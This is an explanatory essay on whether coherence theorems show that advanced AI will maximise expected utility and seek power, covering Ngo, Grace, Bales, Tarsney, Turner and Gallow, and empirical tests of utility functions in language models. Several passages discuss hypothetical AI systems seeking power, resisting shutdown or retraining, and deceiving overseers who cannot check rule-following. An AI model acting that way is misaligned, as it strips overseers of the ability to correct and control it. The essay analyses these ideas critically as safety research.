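In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI-safety researcher Richard Ngo asked whether coherence means anything when applied to real behaviour. The VNM axioms apply to an agent's hypothetical choices at a single time, but Yudkowsky's prediction is about what people will observe an AI doing over time, so it needs a definition of coherence for observed behaviour. Ngo tried two definitions and later added a note that he was no longer confident either was useful.

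A utility function can be defined over trajectories, in which case no behaviour is incoherent. It can also be defined over states, which are snapshots of the world at one instant, and a coherent agent then always takes the action that leads to the best states in expectation. An agent seems incoherent under this second definition if it pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, when it could have stayed where it was.

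Ngo objects to defining utility over states, because no theorem requires it and some ordinary goals depend on more than the state of the world at one time. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No single snapshot need show whether they succeeded, because the records could be lost or forged. Shah suggested to him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who think it matters to keep promises or avoid lying, whatever the results, also care about more than the final state.

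Also, no one returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older and remembers the journey. If we count every such difference, no sequence of choices is incoherent, even when outcomes are states. We normally ignore these differences. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, your friends will think you inconsistent. But the second time, you remember having refused, and the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory.

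A commenter on Ngo's essay tried to repair the definition by grouping trajectories. Two trajectories would count as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents, such as a company training an AI, is likely to treat them differently. Nobody is likely to care which random pattern of twitches a robot produces, so a utility function over these outcomes couldn't single out the pattern that occurred. This is the most promising repair, and it resembles how economists choose the goods. Ngo replied that it relies on facts about which goals to expect in AI systems, and that a writer who has those facts gains little from a coherence argument. That seems too dismissive, because once the grouping is fixed, the theorems show which combinations of choices are inconsistent, and we couldn't have learned that from the facts about goals.

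Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to speak instead of goal-directedness, which is openly informal. Grace replies that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, so pressure towards coherence can still make some behaviour more likely. Ngo answers that nobody has explained what those preferences are in a real system without appealing to its behaviour. He compares expected utility to health points in video games. Health points are related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but trying to maximise them would not help a doctor design an artificial liver.

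### What a writer has to specify

Shah still holds his main claim, that coherence arguments don't show that AI is dangerous without assumptions about the world or the utility function, and none of the replies refutes it. He agrees that his slogan about all behaviour misleads people who read it in isolation, and that the theorems have content for particular systems once the assumptions are in place. He also thinks that people may well build goal-directed AI.

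Yudkowsky thinks the objection misses his point, because training that grades results would remove any preference for going in circles. This claim about training excludes a preference that the theorems allow. His examples also specify what the agent wants. Robert, for instance, cares only about how many lives he saves. The problem arises when a writer applies the conclusion to AI in general without specifying what the AI wants.

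For a claim that an AI will maximise expected utility to exclude anything, the writer has to state four things:

1. Which differences between outcomes count. Final fruit and money will do, and so will lives saved or the closing balance of an account.
2. What is fixed about the utility function. It might have to increase with money, or stay the same from one run to the next.
3. What the agent may believe. As Bales notes, unrestricted probabilities also make the theory fit anything. An agent that cares only about fruit and money would sensibly pay for all three moves if it believed that the third would win it $1 million.
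4. Which choices the observer will see, and at least one pattern among them that would refute the claim.

The claim that a superintelligent AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser does not specify what the utility function is defined over, whether it stays fixed, which outcomes it ranks higher, or how accurate the AI's beliefs are. A more specific claim would be that an automated trader, whatever goods it starts with, will act as if it maximised a fixed function of its final stock and cash, in which more cash is better, and that its beliefs about prices will be roughly accurate. The claim could add that the trader will not pay to swap each of three goods for the next in a circle. These predictions could be tested and might be false. Whether such a trader would also try to gain power depends on which outcomes it values and what it can do.

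## Whether training would make an AI coherent, and what it would then do

Anyone who predicts that an automated trader won't pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started needs a reason to think that training would remove the habit. Yudkowsky argues in his Arbital article on optimised agents that going in circles wastes money, and that nearly every way of improving a system penalises waste, even if nobody involved knows the VNM axioms. A programmer who sees an AI spend $150 on taxi rides that end where they began will change the program. Reinforcement learning will make such trips rarer, and an evolutionary search will favour variants that don't take them.

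Yudkowsky allows for some lapses, since perfect coherence takes too much computation. Suppose an AI gives a mathematical conjecture a 30% chance of being true. Asked later how likely it is that the conjecture and a certain lemma are both true, it says 40%, because the lemma suggests a proof. The answers conflict, since two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. Yudkowsky predicts only that people won't be able to say in advance where a large, damaging lapse will occur, because a system more capable than they are can also find and correct any lapse they can easily predict. An observer more capable than the system might still find many such lapses.

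He also listed ways the prediction could fail. Some lapses may do so little harm that removing them isn't worth any computing power. A developer might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous hardware and never letting the system rewrite itself. Or there might be something better than expected utility that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky gave a 75% chance that a system powerful enough to affect human survival will have undergone strong, general optimisation. He advised developers not to rely on coherence for safety unless they have a fallback.

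### Where the pressure gives out

Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI safety, described three circumstances in which optimisation might leave a system incoherent. One is an unfamiliar situation. Developers can't train a system on every input it will meet, so an AI that trades sensibly in familiar markets may trade in circles in a new one. Training on a wide enough range of cases might instead produce a system that explicitly maximises expected utility in every situation. But it could then value surprising things in unfamiliar cases, and Dai thinks humans are a good example of this.

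The cost of computing is another reason an AI might stay partly incoherent. If computing is expensive, removing a small inconsistency may cost more than it saves. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested keeping AI systems safe by optimising them to use little computing power. Dai cautions that computing keeps getting cheaper, so developers would have to go on treating it as more expensive than it is, and the first to stop would gain an advantage.

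Developers may also want a system to stay incoherent. Peter Eckersley proposed that an AI faced with several moral theories should pick one at random for each decision, much as people seem to do. Thornley's plan to train agents with preferential gaps similarly gives up an expected-utility representation for the sake of safety. Dai warns that Eckersley's AI might not stay as its developers built it, because the part that represents one theory could use its turn to rewrite the whole system in that theory's favour, or the parts could bargain and merge.

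### Whether an incoherent agent would want to change

Grace sees three ways incoherent preferences might disappear. The agent might revise them, the process that produces the agent might revise them, or more coherent rivals might outcompete the agent. In any of these cases, as she replied to Shah, pressure towards coherence could make some behaviours more common without ruling any out.

In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. If the program wants its owner to have both a good membership and money, but weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly these purchases.

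This assumes that preferences exist inside an agent, apart from its behaviour. Grace illustrates this with two couples in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying a chat. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

Ngo's objection that nobody can identify a real system's preferences without appealing to its behaviour applies here too. We know about the couples because we can ask them. Ngo points out that Grace herself describes behaviour when she suggests that a preference would be a tendency to act in ways that favour some outcomes across a range of circumstances. A commenter took up his comparison with health points in video games and said that a theorem about them would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first, even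 if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo accepted that use. Grace's argument depends on evidence about what goes on inside a system, and she describes the kind of evidence but doesn't supply it.

If we grant Grace the internal preferences, her account of what happens next is plausible. An agent that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is unlikely to end up wanting to ride a dolphin, or wanting a particular sequence of purchases for its own sake. It will waste less and so pursue much the same things more forcefully, just as a company that changes its chief executive and plans every few months would achieve more if it kept any one of those executives. But Grace admits that the pressure toward coherence may be weak, since humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

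Shah accepts that a system that already cares about something may come to pursue it more consistently. He objected to the earlier inference that an intelligent system will care about something, and he thought it questionable whether GPT-3 cared about anything.

It is also unclear whether an incoherent agent's own preferences give it a reason to become coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Starting with four apples, it will swap two of them for $1 each, then swap the $2 for one apple. It now has three apples, but by its own preferences each swap left it as well off as before. Taken together, the swaps imply that it values three apples as much as four, and repeating them implies that it values one apple as much as four. It therefore has no reason to mind the loss or to become coherent.

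The problem with this argument is that it links the swaps by transitivity, which the agent violates. The agent may still prefer four apples to three when asked directly. Each swap then fits its preferences but the overall result doesn't, and those preferences don't determine whether it should make the swaps or avoid the result.

Bales describes an agent for which reform has a definite cost. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is training its successor. To make the successor transitive, it has to change one of these preferences, so suppose the successor prefers A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, spending resources on something its maker considers a step down. (This assumes that the maker cares about what happens and not about which of them brings it about.)

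The argument that an AI would be pushed toward coherence is stronger when the developer does the pushing. If you wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays, you will want to change its preferences even if they are consistent. You correct the AI because you care about money, and the correction makes it more consistent in whatever you measure. A company that checks only a trading program's profits would remove circular trades that lose money but might never notice circular choices about anything else.

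### The costs and benefits of being unexploitable

The second premise of the coherence argument, in Bales's version, is that advanced AI will not be exploitable at all. Bales rejects it because complete immunity would probably cost more than it is worth. He begins with company boards, which face fierce competition and often decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

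| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On a board of three directors, Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice choose Z over X. The board's preferences form a cycle even though each director's are transitive, so in principle somebody could charge the board a fee for every change of plan. Democracies can also cycle as one government replaces another. Companies and countries keep voting anyway, presumably because the danger is small or voting has other advantages.

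This is suggestive but, as Bales says, far from decisive. Boards vote partly because each director is entitled to a say, and nobody owes the parts of an AI a say. His other preliminary evidence is that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. A more intelligent agent makes finer distinctions, so it has more preferences to keep consistent. (Researchers have since looked for a similar pattern in language models.)

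Bales's main argument is that immunity to exploitation benefits an AI only if something would otherwise exploit its preferences. An adversary usually has to know about the preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit. Bales allows that events could also lead an AI round its circle of preferences by accident, and that an adversary who had read its source code would find weaknesses more easily.

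Satisfying the axioms also wouldn't protect the AI from most of the ways people take advantage of one another. Fraudsters lie to their victims, investors profit from knowing more than the other side, and states threaten to invade. All of these work on a perfect expected-utility maximiser, even though it has no circular preferences to exploit.

Immunity has three drawbacks. First, work spent removing inconsistencies can't go into something else, such as making the AI better at judging shares, which might protect its money more effectively. Second, immunity takes computation. Fifty yes-or-no facts about the world allow more than a quadrillion possible states, and an exact calculation has to consider them all. An AI that only acts as if it had done the calculation must have solved the same problem in some other way. An AI could use a cruder description of the world or an approximation, so Bales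 doesn't think intractability is decisive, but getting closer to the exact answer takes more computing. Third, if an AI trains a successor, the successor may pursue things its maker doesn't want.

Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that training will push advanced AI towards approximating an agent that can't be exploited, especially in situations it is likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim. Both expect few blatant lapses in dealings with humans, without expecting the axioms to hold everywhere. But a simple patch might be enough to satisfy the weaker claim. An AI that refused any third swap in a row would be safe from the simplest money pumps and could keep its circular preferences.

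*Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a LessWrong post, argues that if AI systems turn out not to be strongly coherent, the usual arguments about power and self-preservation may still be relevant, but the systems could behave very differently from what those arguments describe.

### Why an expected-utility maximiser might seek power

Many writers infer that a system that does maximise expected utility will seek power. They rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Omohundro's drives are an early version of this idea, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests it with a model that assumes very little about an agent's goals. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but doubts that coherence arguments show that they do.

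In Tarsney's model, the agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite set of outcomes. Each position in the tree makes a range of lotteries over outcomes available, depending on how the agent chooses from there. A position gives more power if the range is wider. Tarsney then imagines drawing the agent's utility function at random under three conditions:

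- Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, so no outcome is favoured in advance.
- Every region of possible utility functions has some chance of containing the one drawn.
- The chance that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

The results depend on what makes one range wider than another.

| Position 1 gives more power than position 2 because | What the random agent chooses |
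|---|---|
| It offers every lottery that position 2 offers, and others | Position 1 more often |
| Its range extends beyond position 2's in every direction | Position 1, with probability 1 |
| It meets the condition in the first row after we relabel the outcomes | Position 1 at least as often |
| It meets the condition in the second row after we relabel the outcomes | Position 1 more often |

For the second row, suppose position 2 gives three outcomes an equal chance. Position 1 lets the agent raise the chance of any one of them to a half, leaving a quarter for each of the others. An agent with utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 has an expected utility of about 0.57 at position 2 and 0.675 at position 1, so it would accept up to a 16% risk of its worst outcome to reach position 1. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes would accept some risk.

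Relabelling matters because an agent may have more options without having more of the ones it wants. In an example of Tarsney's, going up gives three outcomes the chances (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes in the up option, it becomes the first of the down options, so going down offers a relabelled copy of what going up offers, plus another option. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

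These results support some of the usual claims. A surviving agent could in principle do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, so survival gives it at least as much power. An agent given free information can ignore it and act as it would have without it. Money and computing power often help with many goals, though the claim that they help with every goal is an idealisation.

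But real options usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other nine equal chances. The second position lets it raise one outcome's chance to 3/12 and leaves each of the others at 1/12.

| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule one outcome out | Expected utility if it can make one outcome likelier |
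|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Which position is more attractive depends on the kind of goals that agents tend to have, and the three conditions don't specify this.

The prediction that an agent would seek power is firmer if it could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers would want that unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to try for it. We can predict much less from the theorems in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life.

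An agent can also have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends order a pizza together and each would accept any toppings another suggested, all of them have absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, and a theorem about a single agent can't establish that this will happen.

### How much depends on what the agent values

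Alex Turner proved related theorems for reinforcement learning and extended them from reward functions to VNM preferences. In the environments his theorems cover, an agent does best under most coherent rankings of outcomes by staying alive and keeping its options open. This no longer holds if the agent may have any preferences over complete records of its actions and observations.

To see why, we can imagine an agent that presses a button twice, choosing left or right each time. If it presses left first, it gets prize a whatever it presses next. If it presses right first, its second press decides whether it gets a or b. We assign each thing the agent can tell apart a value drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent tosses a coin when it is indifferent.

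| What has its own value | Number of values | Chance that it keeps its options open |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | 2 | 3/4 |
| The first press and the prize | 3 | 2/3 |
| The full record of presses | 4 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the agent presses right if it prefers b and tosses a coin if it prefers a. In the last row, each button begins two of the four records, so neither has an advantage. The second press after "left" achieves nothing, but the agent may still care about it. If pressing left switched the agent off, there would be only three records and the chance would return to 2/3.

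Shah said that a coherence argument needs an extra assumption, such as the existence of a resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Turner replied that the argument already specifies what the agent is coherent about. They disagreed mainly over what counts as an assumption. On either view, a writer has to say whether the agent values prizes or button presses.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers cases like the second row. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires concern whole worlds, including what she does in them. He assumes that our expectation of how much she values a world is the same for every world, that she is as likely to value a world a given amount above this expectation as the same amount below it, and that knowing how much she values one world doesn't help us predict how much she values the others. In a one-off choice between two acts,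 Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. She is no more likely to prefer seizing a power station to gardening than the reverse, because she may dislike seizing power stations.

Gallow does find three tendencies. One is that if we draw Sia's values from the same bell curve, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act's expected utility averages the values of the worlds it might lead to, and averaging makes extreme values rarer. An act with a certain result is therefore more likely than an uncertain one to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. In one of his examples with three acts, the chances of her choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%. This tendency doesn't obviously favour improving her own mind or inventing new technology, since the results of both are hard to predict.

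She is also more likely to keep her current desires in many simple cases. If she keeps them, she can choose the better of a and b, whereas if she changes them, she will certainly choose a. For the same reason, she tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later. If she can take a prize now or wait for a choice of others, she will usually wait.

The option that leaves more choices for later can also be the more dangerous one. Suppose Sia, whose desires are random, can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Gallow calculates that, all else being equal, she is much more likely to play, because many more plans begin that way. This refutes the general claim that random desires favour self-preservation, although outside such games staying alive usually brings more choices.

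He also distinguishes whether something is worth having from whether it is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help you with most of your goals, but you probably won't try to become one, because it would take a long time and you might fail. Supporters of instrumental convergence often reply that such drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so they are already assuming something about its desires. He concludes that the three tendencies at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default result of building superintelligence.

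Tarsney and Gallow both use random goals to represent ignorance, and neither shows that training produces such goals. Developers train systems for particular tasks, which may make some dangerous goals less likely and others, such as increasing a measured score, more likely.

### Agents with preferences about their own actions

An essay posted to LessWrong in 2026 argues that developers could use this freedom deliberately, by training agents to care about what they do as well as what results. Its main example starts with a financial trader that cares only about profit, called the reference trader. A second trader gets a utility of 1 for doing what the reference trader would do and 0 for anything else, so it earns exactly as much. The essay then changes the rule for cases where the reference trader would break the law, so that the second trader gets 1 only for making no trade. The second trader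 still maximises a utility function, and it has no reason to break the law.

The example shows that such a utility function is possible, but it overstates how competitive the law-abiding trader would be. Suppose the reference trader can make $10 illegally or $8 legally, and takes the $10. Its law-abiding copy makes nothing. A better design would pick the most profitable legal trade and earn $8, still less than $10. The cost of obeying the law depends on how often breaking it pays and how often regulators notice.

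The essay's other example is a chess program that plays far better than any human but considers only legal moves, so it never tries to hack its opponent's computer. This shows that a system can be extremely capable within a narrow range of actions, though the permitted actions are harder to list for a task like running a company.

The author accepts that training for good conduct has costs. An AI trader's profits arrive daily, for example, while verdicts on whether its trades were legal may take years. As a rough upper limit on the extra cost, developers could train an unrestricted agent and then train another to imitate it except where it breaks the rules, which would take two training runs instead of one. An existing method, MONA, rewards an agent for the result of its current step and for an overseer's judgement of the action, but not for later results, so the agent gains nothing from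 a plan to manipulate its rewards over several steps.

The proposal faces several objections, some of which the author raises:

- If the unrestricted agent is superintelligent, it may do its damage before anyone can train the safer copy.
- Overseers may be unable to tell whether a very capable agent is obeying a rule such as "don't deceive us", and training on the easiest signals could teach it to deceive them more subtly.
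- A developer that drops the restrictions may outcompete the others, especially in a race to superintelligence.
- AI systems that take over AI research might treat the restrictions as obstacles and remove them from their successors.

The author replies that the proposal is mainly for systems at about human level, which could help people decide how to proceed, and that good public oversight would reduce the incentive to drop the restrictions. This reply limits the claim considerably and doesn't show that a restricted superintelligence would stay restricted.

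A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, thinks the debate becomes clearer if we ask whether an agent cares about the future instead of whether it satisfies the VNM axioms. Developers may train a model to be helpful and honest now, but the model may also come to want to stay that way. It would then have a reason to prevent changes to itself, unless something else it cared about outweighed this. For example, a trader that wants all its future trades to be legal might resist a new owner who planned to retrain it, while one that wants only its present trade to be legal would have no such reason to resist.

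### The premises about goals

Bales suggests that a "broadly-scoped" utility function would make the forecast important as well as informative. Such a function covers long periods and large areas, and the agent never gets enough of what it values. Four chess programs, each of which we can represent as an expected-utility maximiser, show how much scope matters.

| What the program values | Does it have a reason to seek power or resist shutdown? |
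|---|---|
| Choosing a good legal move in the present position | No, once it has moved |
| Winning the present game | Perhaps, until the game ends |
| Winning as many games as possible, at any time and place | Yes, with no obvious limit |
| The same, with a penalty for resisting shutdown that no number of wins could outweigh | It may seek resources but won't resist shutdown |

Omohundro's argument that a chess machine should try to stay on applies to the third program. To reach that conclusion about AI in general, a writer has to argue that the system will have preferences about results in the world, that these preferences will extend far into the future and be hard to satisfy, and that no preference about its own conduct will outweigh them. The axioms imply none of these claims. The writer also has to show that the benefits of power would outweigh the drawbacks of getting it in the situations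 the system will face, and that the system's goals will conflict with what people want.

Bales thinks evidence about an AI's goals could come from studying current training methods, if future systems are developed from them, or from an argument that capable agents tend to have simple utility functions. Simplicity alone wouldn't be enough to identify the goals, because "choose a good legal move" is about as simple as "win as many games as possible".

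## How to test a claim that a language model has a utility function

Researchers can ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and check whether a utility function fits the answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models and concluded that they have value systems of their own, which become more coherent as models get larger. Several studies from 2026 have tested parts of this conclusion on newer models.

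### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 18 open-weight models and 5 proprietary ones. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with only one letter. In most experiments they repeated each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the outcomes, because some models favour one letter regardless of which outcome it labels.

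A language model may choose x over y on one occasion and y over x on the next. To allow for this, the researchers used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one question to the next along a bell curve. If the curve for x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

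The answers could easily have failed to fit the formula, which has only two numbers per outcome to account for all 124,750 pairs of the 500 outcomes. Choosing by coin toss would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the researchers found cycles in fewer than 1% of the sets they sampled. The fitted utilities also predicted answers left out of the fitting, more accurately for larger models. Since the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance, they couldn't explain away a cycle by redescribing the outcomes. These results are good evidence that large models' answers to such questions roughly follow a ranking.

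The fit is only rough, though. An exact utility function allows no cycles, while a rate just under 1% would mean about 200,000 cycles among the 20.7 million possible sets of three outcomes. Sampling at random also makes the test fairly easy, because few choosers would be inconsistent in ranking a kayak, an asteroid strike and a fall in poverty. Cycles are more likely among outcomes of similar value.

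Mazeika and colleagues then looked for signs that the numbers behave like utilities:

- They fitted a utility to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. The average error fell as models got larger. It also fell for events without stated odds, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, which they compared with victories by particular candidates.
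- They wrote 20 scenarios in which one state of affairs makes another more likely. Larger models valued the earlier states more nearly in line with where they led. The pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that working hard made a promotion less likely, for example.
- They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.
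- They worked out exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American.

The researchers also asked about futures in which a model's present preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. Of the results, this one is closest to the worry that AI will resist correction, but the researchers say it doesn't show present models actively resisting changes to their values. Larger models also tended to assign lower utility to outcomes in which an AI gained coercive power.

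### Where the scale comes from

*Utility Engineering* describes a utility function as unique up to monotonic transformations, which are changes that preserve the order of the utilities. This is correct if the function only ranks outcomes, but averaging utilities over a lottery requires a von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) scale.

The Thurstonian formula estimates the gaps between outcomes from how often the language model's choices contradict each other. Suppose the model chooses A over B 84% of the time, and B over C 84% of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the formula puts A one unit above B and B one unit above C, and it predicts that the model will choose A over C 98% of the time. A VNM scale gets its gaps from the gambles an agent will accept. The Thurstonian scale roughly predicts the values that large models assign to lotteries, which is a substantive finding because the two methods needn't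 agree.

This way of measuring gaps works less well as models become more decisive. If a model always made the same choice from each pair, any numbers in the right order would fit, as long as they were far enough apart relative to the noise. The researchers would then need lotteries to measure the gaps.

A model can also violate independence even if its average error on lotteries is small. Rhoda, for example, makes the Allais choices, but her values for the three gambles differ from their expected utilities by an average of only about 6% of the length of her scale. To find out whether a model makes the same choices, a tester has to offer it the Allais pairs.

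Exchange rates need less than averages do. If a model is indifferent between saving ten people in one country and one in another, that is a fact about its ranking. But Mazeika and colleagues read the rates off fitted curves. For each group X, they assumed that the utility of N lives is

U(N) = a ln N + b,

with a and b specific to the group. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0 for Americans, while a is 1 and b is 2.3 for Japanese people. Then one Japanese life matches ten American lives, 100 match 1,000, and so on. If we change a for Japanese people to 0.5, one life still matches ten, but 100 lives now match 100. So a rate of ten to one may hold only for some numbers of lives, and it depends partly on the choice of curve.

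If the curve is a VNM utility function, GPT-4o should also be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and an even chance of saving 1 or 100, because ln 10 is halfway between ln 1 and ln 100. That would be odd, since the gamble saves 50.5 people on average. Anyone who takes the curve as a measure of how GPT-4o values lives could check whether the model is indifferent between the two options.

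One result counts against coherence over time. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a sum due in t months is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its amount. The curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. If k is 0.2, $1,100 in a month is worth about $917 now, so $1,000 now is the better choice. If both delays are a year longer, the $1,000 is worth about $294 and the $1,100 about $306, so the larger sum is better. An agent that applied this curve at every choice would plan to wait for the $1,100, then switch to the $1,000 once it was available.

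### What a forced choice can't reveal

Mazeika and colleagues define completeness correctly and mention that preferential gaps are possible. They measure how confidently a model picks one outcome across repeated and reworded questions, and they treat growing confidence as a form of emerging completeness. But an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences and no confidence, and an agent with a preferential gap may look confident because the instruction to answer only "A" or "B" forces it to choose, and it may always choose the same outcome.

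The researchers' example from GPT-4o shows how hard it is to distinguish indifference from an inability to rank two options. Offered $3,000 or a car, the model answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. The researchers conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". They found that counting such answers as an even split made the utilities of many models fit better, which is reasonable evidence that the answers aren't arbitrary. But a model that couldn't rank the car against any sum from $1,500 to $8,000 would have given the same answers.

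Offering $3,010 would have been more informative, since a model that is exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000 should then take the money. But the Thurstonian formula could still treat a gap in the model's preferences as noise. With a very large variance for the car, it can predict that the model will nearly always choose $3,010 over $3,000 but choose each of them over the car about half the time.

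### Changing the outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from the original 500 and wrote seven versions of each, varying one feature so that each version was better than the last. They discarded doubtful cases, which left 100 sets. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers version 4 to some other statement should also prefer version 5 to it.

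Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the comparisons between a ladder and a statement showed no reversals. The models could usually tell which of two versions of the same statement was better, choosing it 97% of the time when Ajayi and colleagues asked them to compare the two directly. Allowing the GPT-5.4 models to reason before answering reduced reversals, raising the smallest model's score from 25.3% to 58.2%. Size mattered less than reasoning, and the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model scored higher than the largest both with and without it.

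These results weaken the claim that coherence grows with scale, but the scores are easy to misread. A model passes if its choices never move in the wrong direction, even if they never move at all. Claude Opus 4.6 got the top score, 80.1%, although its choices changed little from one version to the next. The lowest score, 10.1%, belongs to a model with no training beyond its initial training on text. Ajayi and colleagues scored it by the probabilities it gave to each answer, so even a tiny dip made it fail.

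A reversal also has two possible explanations. The model may have circular preferences, ranking version 5 above version 4, version 4 above the other statement, and that statement above version 5. Or it may have a preferential gap between the ladder and the other statement, so it has no preference to contradict and picks one only because it has to answer.

### Changing the question

In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options, but every question was still a choice between two outcomes. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, changed the kind of question. They gave six models a description of what a user wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel, then asked for the most the user would pay for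 one item, or how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for one hotel room and $360 for another. If both cost $200, the price of the second could rise by $60 before the user stopped preferring it. If the model instead estimates that the price could rise by only $25, its answers don't fit one set of dollar values.

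Ford and colleagues fitted the best possible value for each item, without assuming anything about which features matter. Five of the six models gave inconsistent answers in all nine groups of questions, and the sixth did so in four. The remaining error averaged 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

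The test assumes that an offer's utility is the item's value minus its price, so the failures rule out only utility functions of that form. A person who felt poorer after spending money might also give answers that don't add up, though that seems unlikely to account for errors of 20% or more on a hotel room. The models were also judging on behalf of an imaginary user, so the results measure the consistency of their judgements and not directly their own preferences. The results do show that a lot can depend on the test's format, since a model may rank items without any cycles and still give dollar amounts that conflict.

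### One noisy ranking or several

Researchers usually assume that a model whose answers conflict has one ranking and makes random errors. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption with seven open-weight models and four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair in both orders and four wordings.

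If a model has a single ranking and departs from it only through random errors, its choices should satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found more and larger violations than random errors would produce, even when they kept the wording and order the same.

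They then supposed that a model has several rankings and draws one at random for each answer. The combined answers can then form a cycle, as the company board's votes did. In most cases the mixture predicted pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1 to nearly 5. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. Denver is actually 19th, so here the multiple rankings reflect confusion about a fact rather than competing values.

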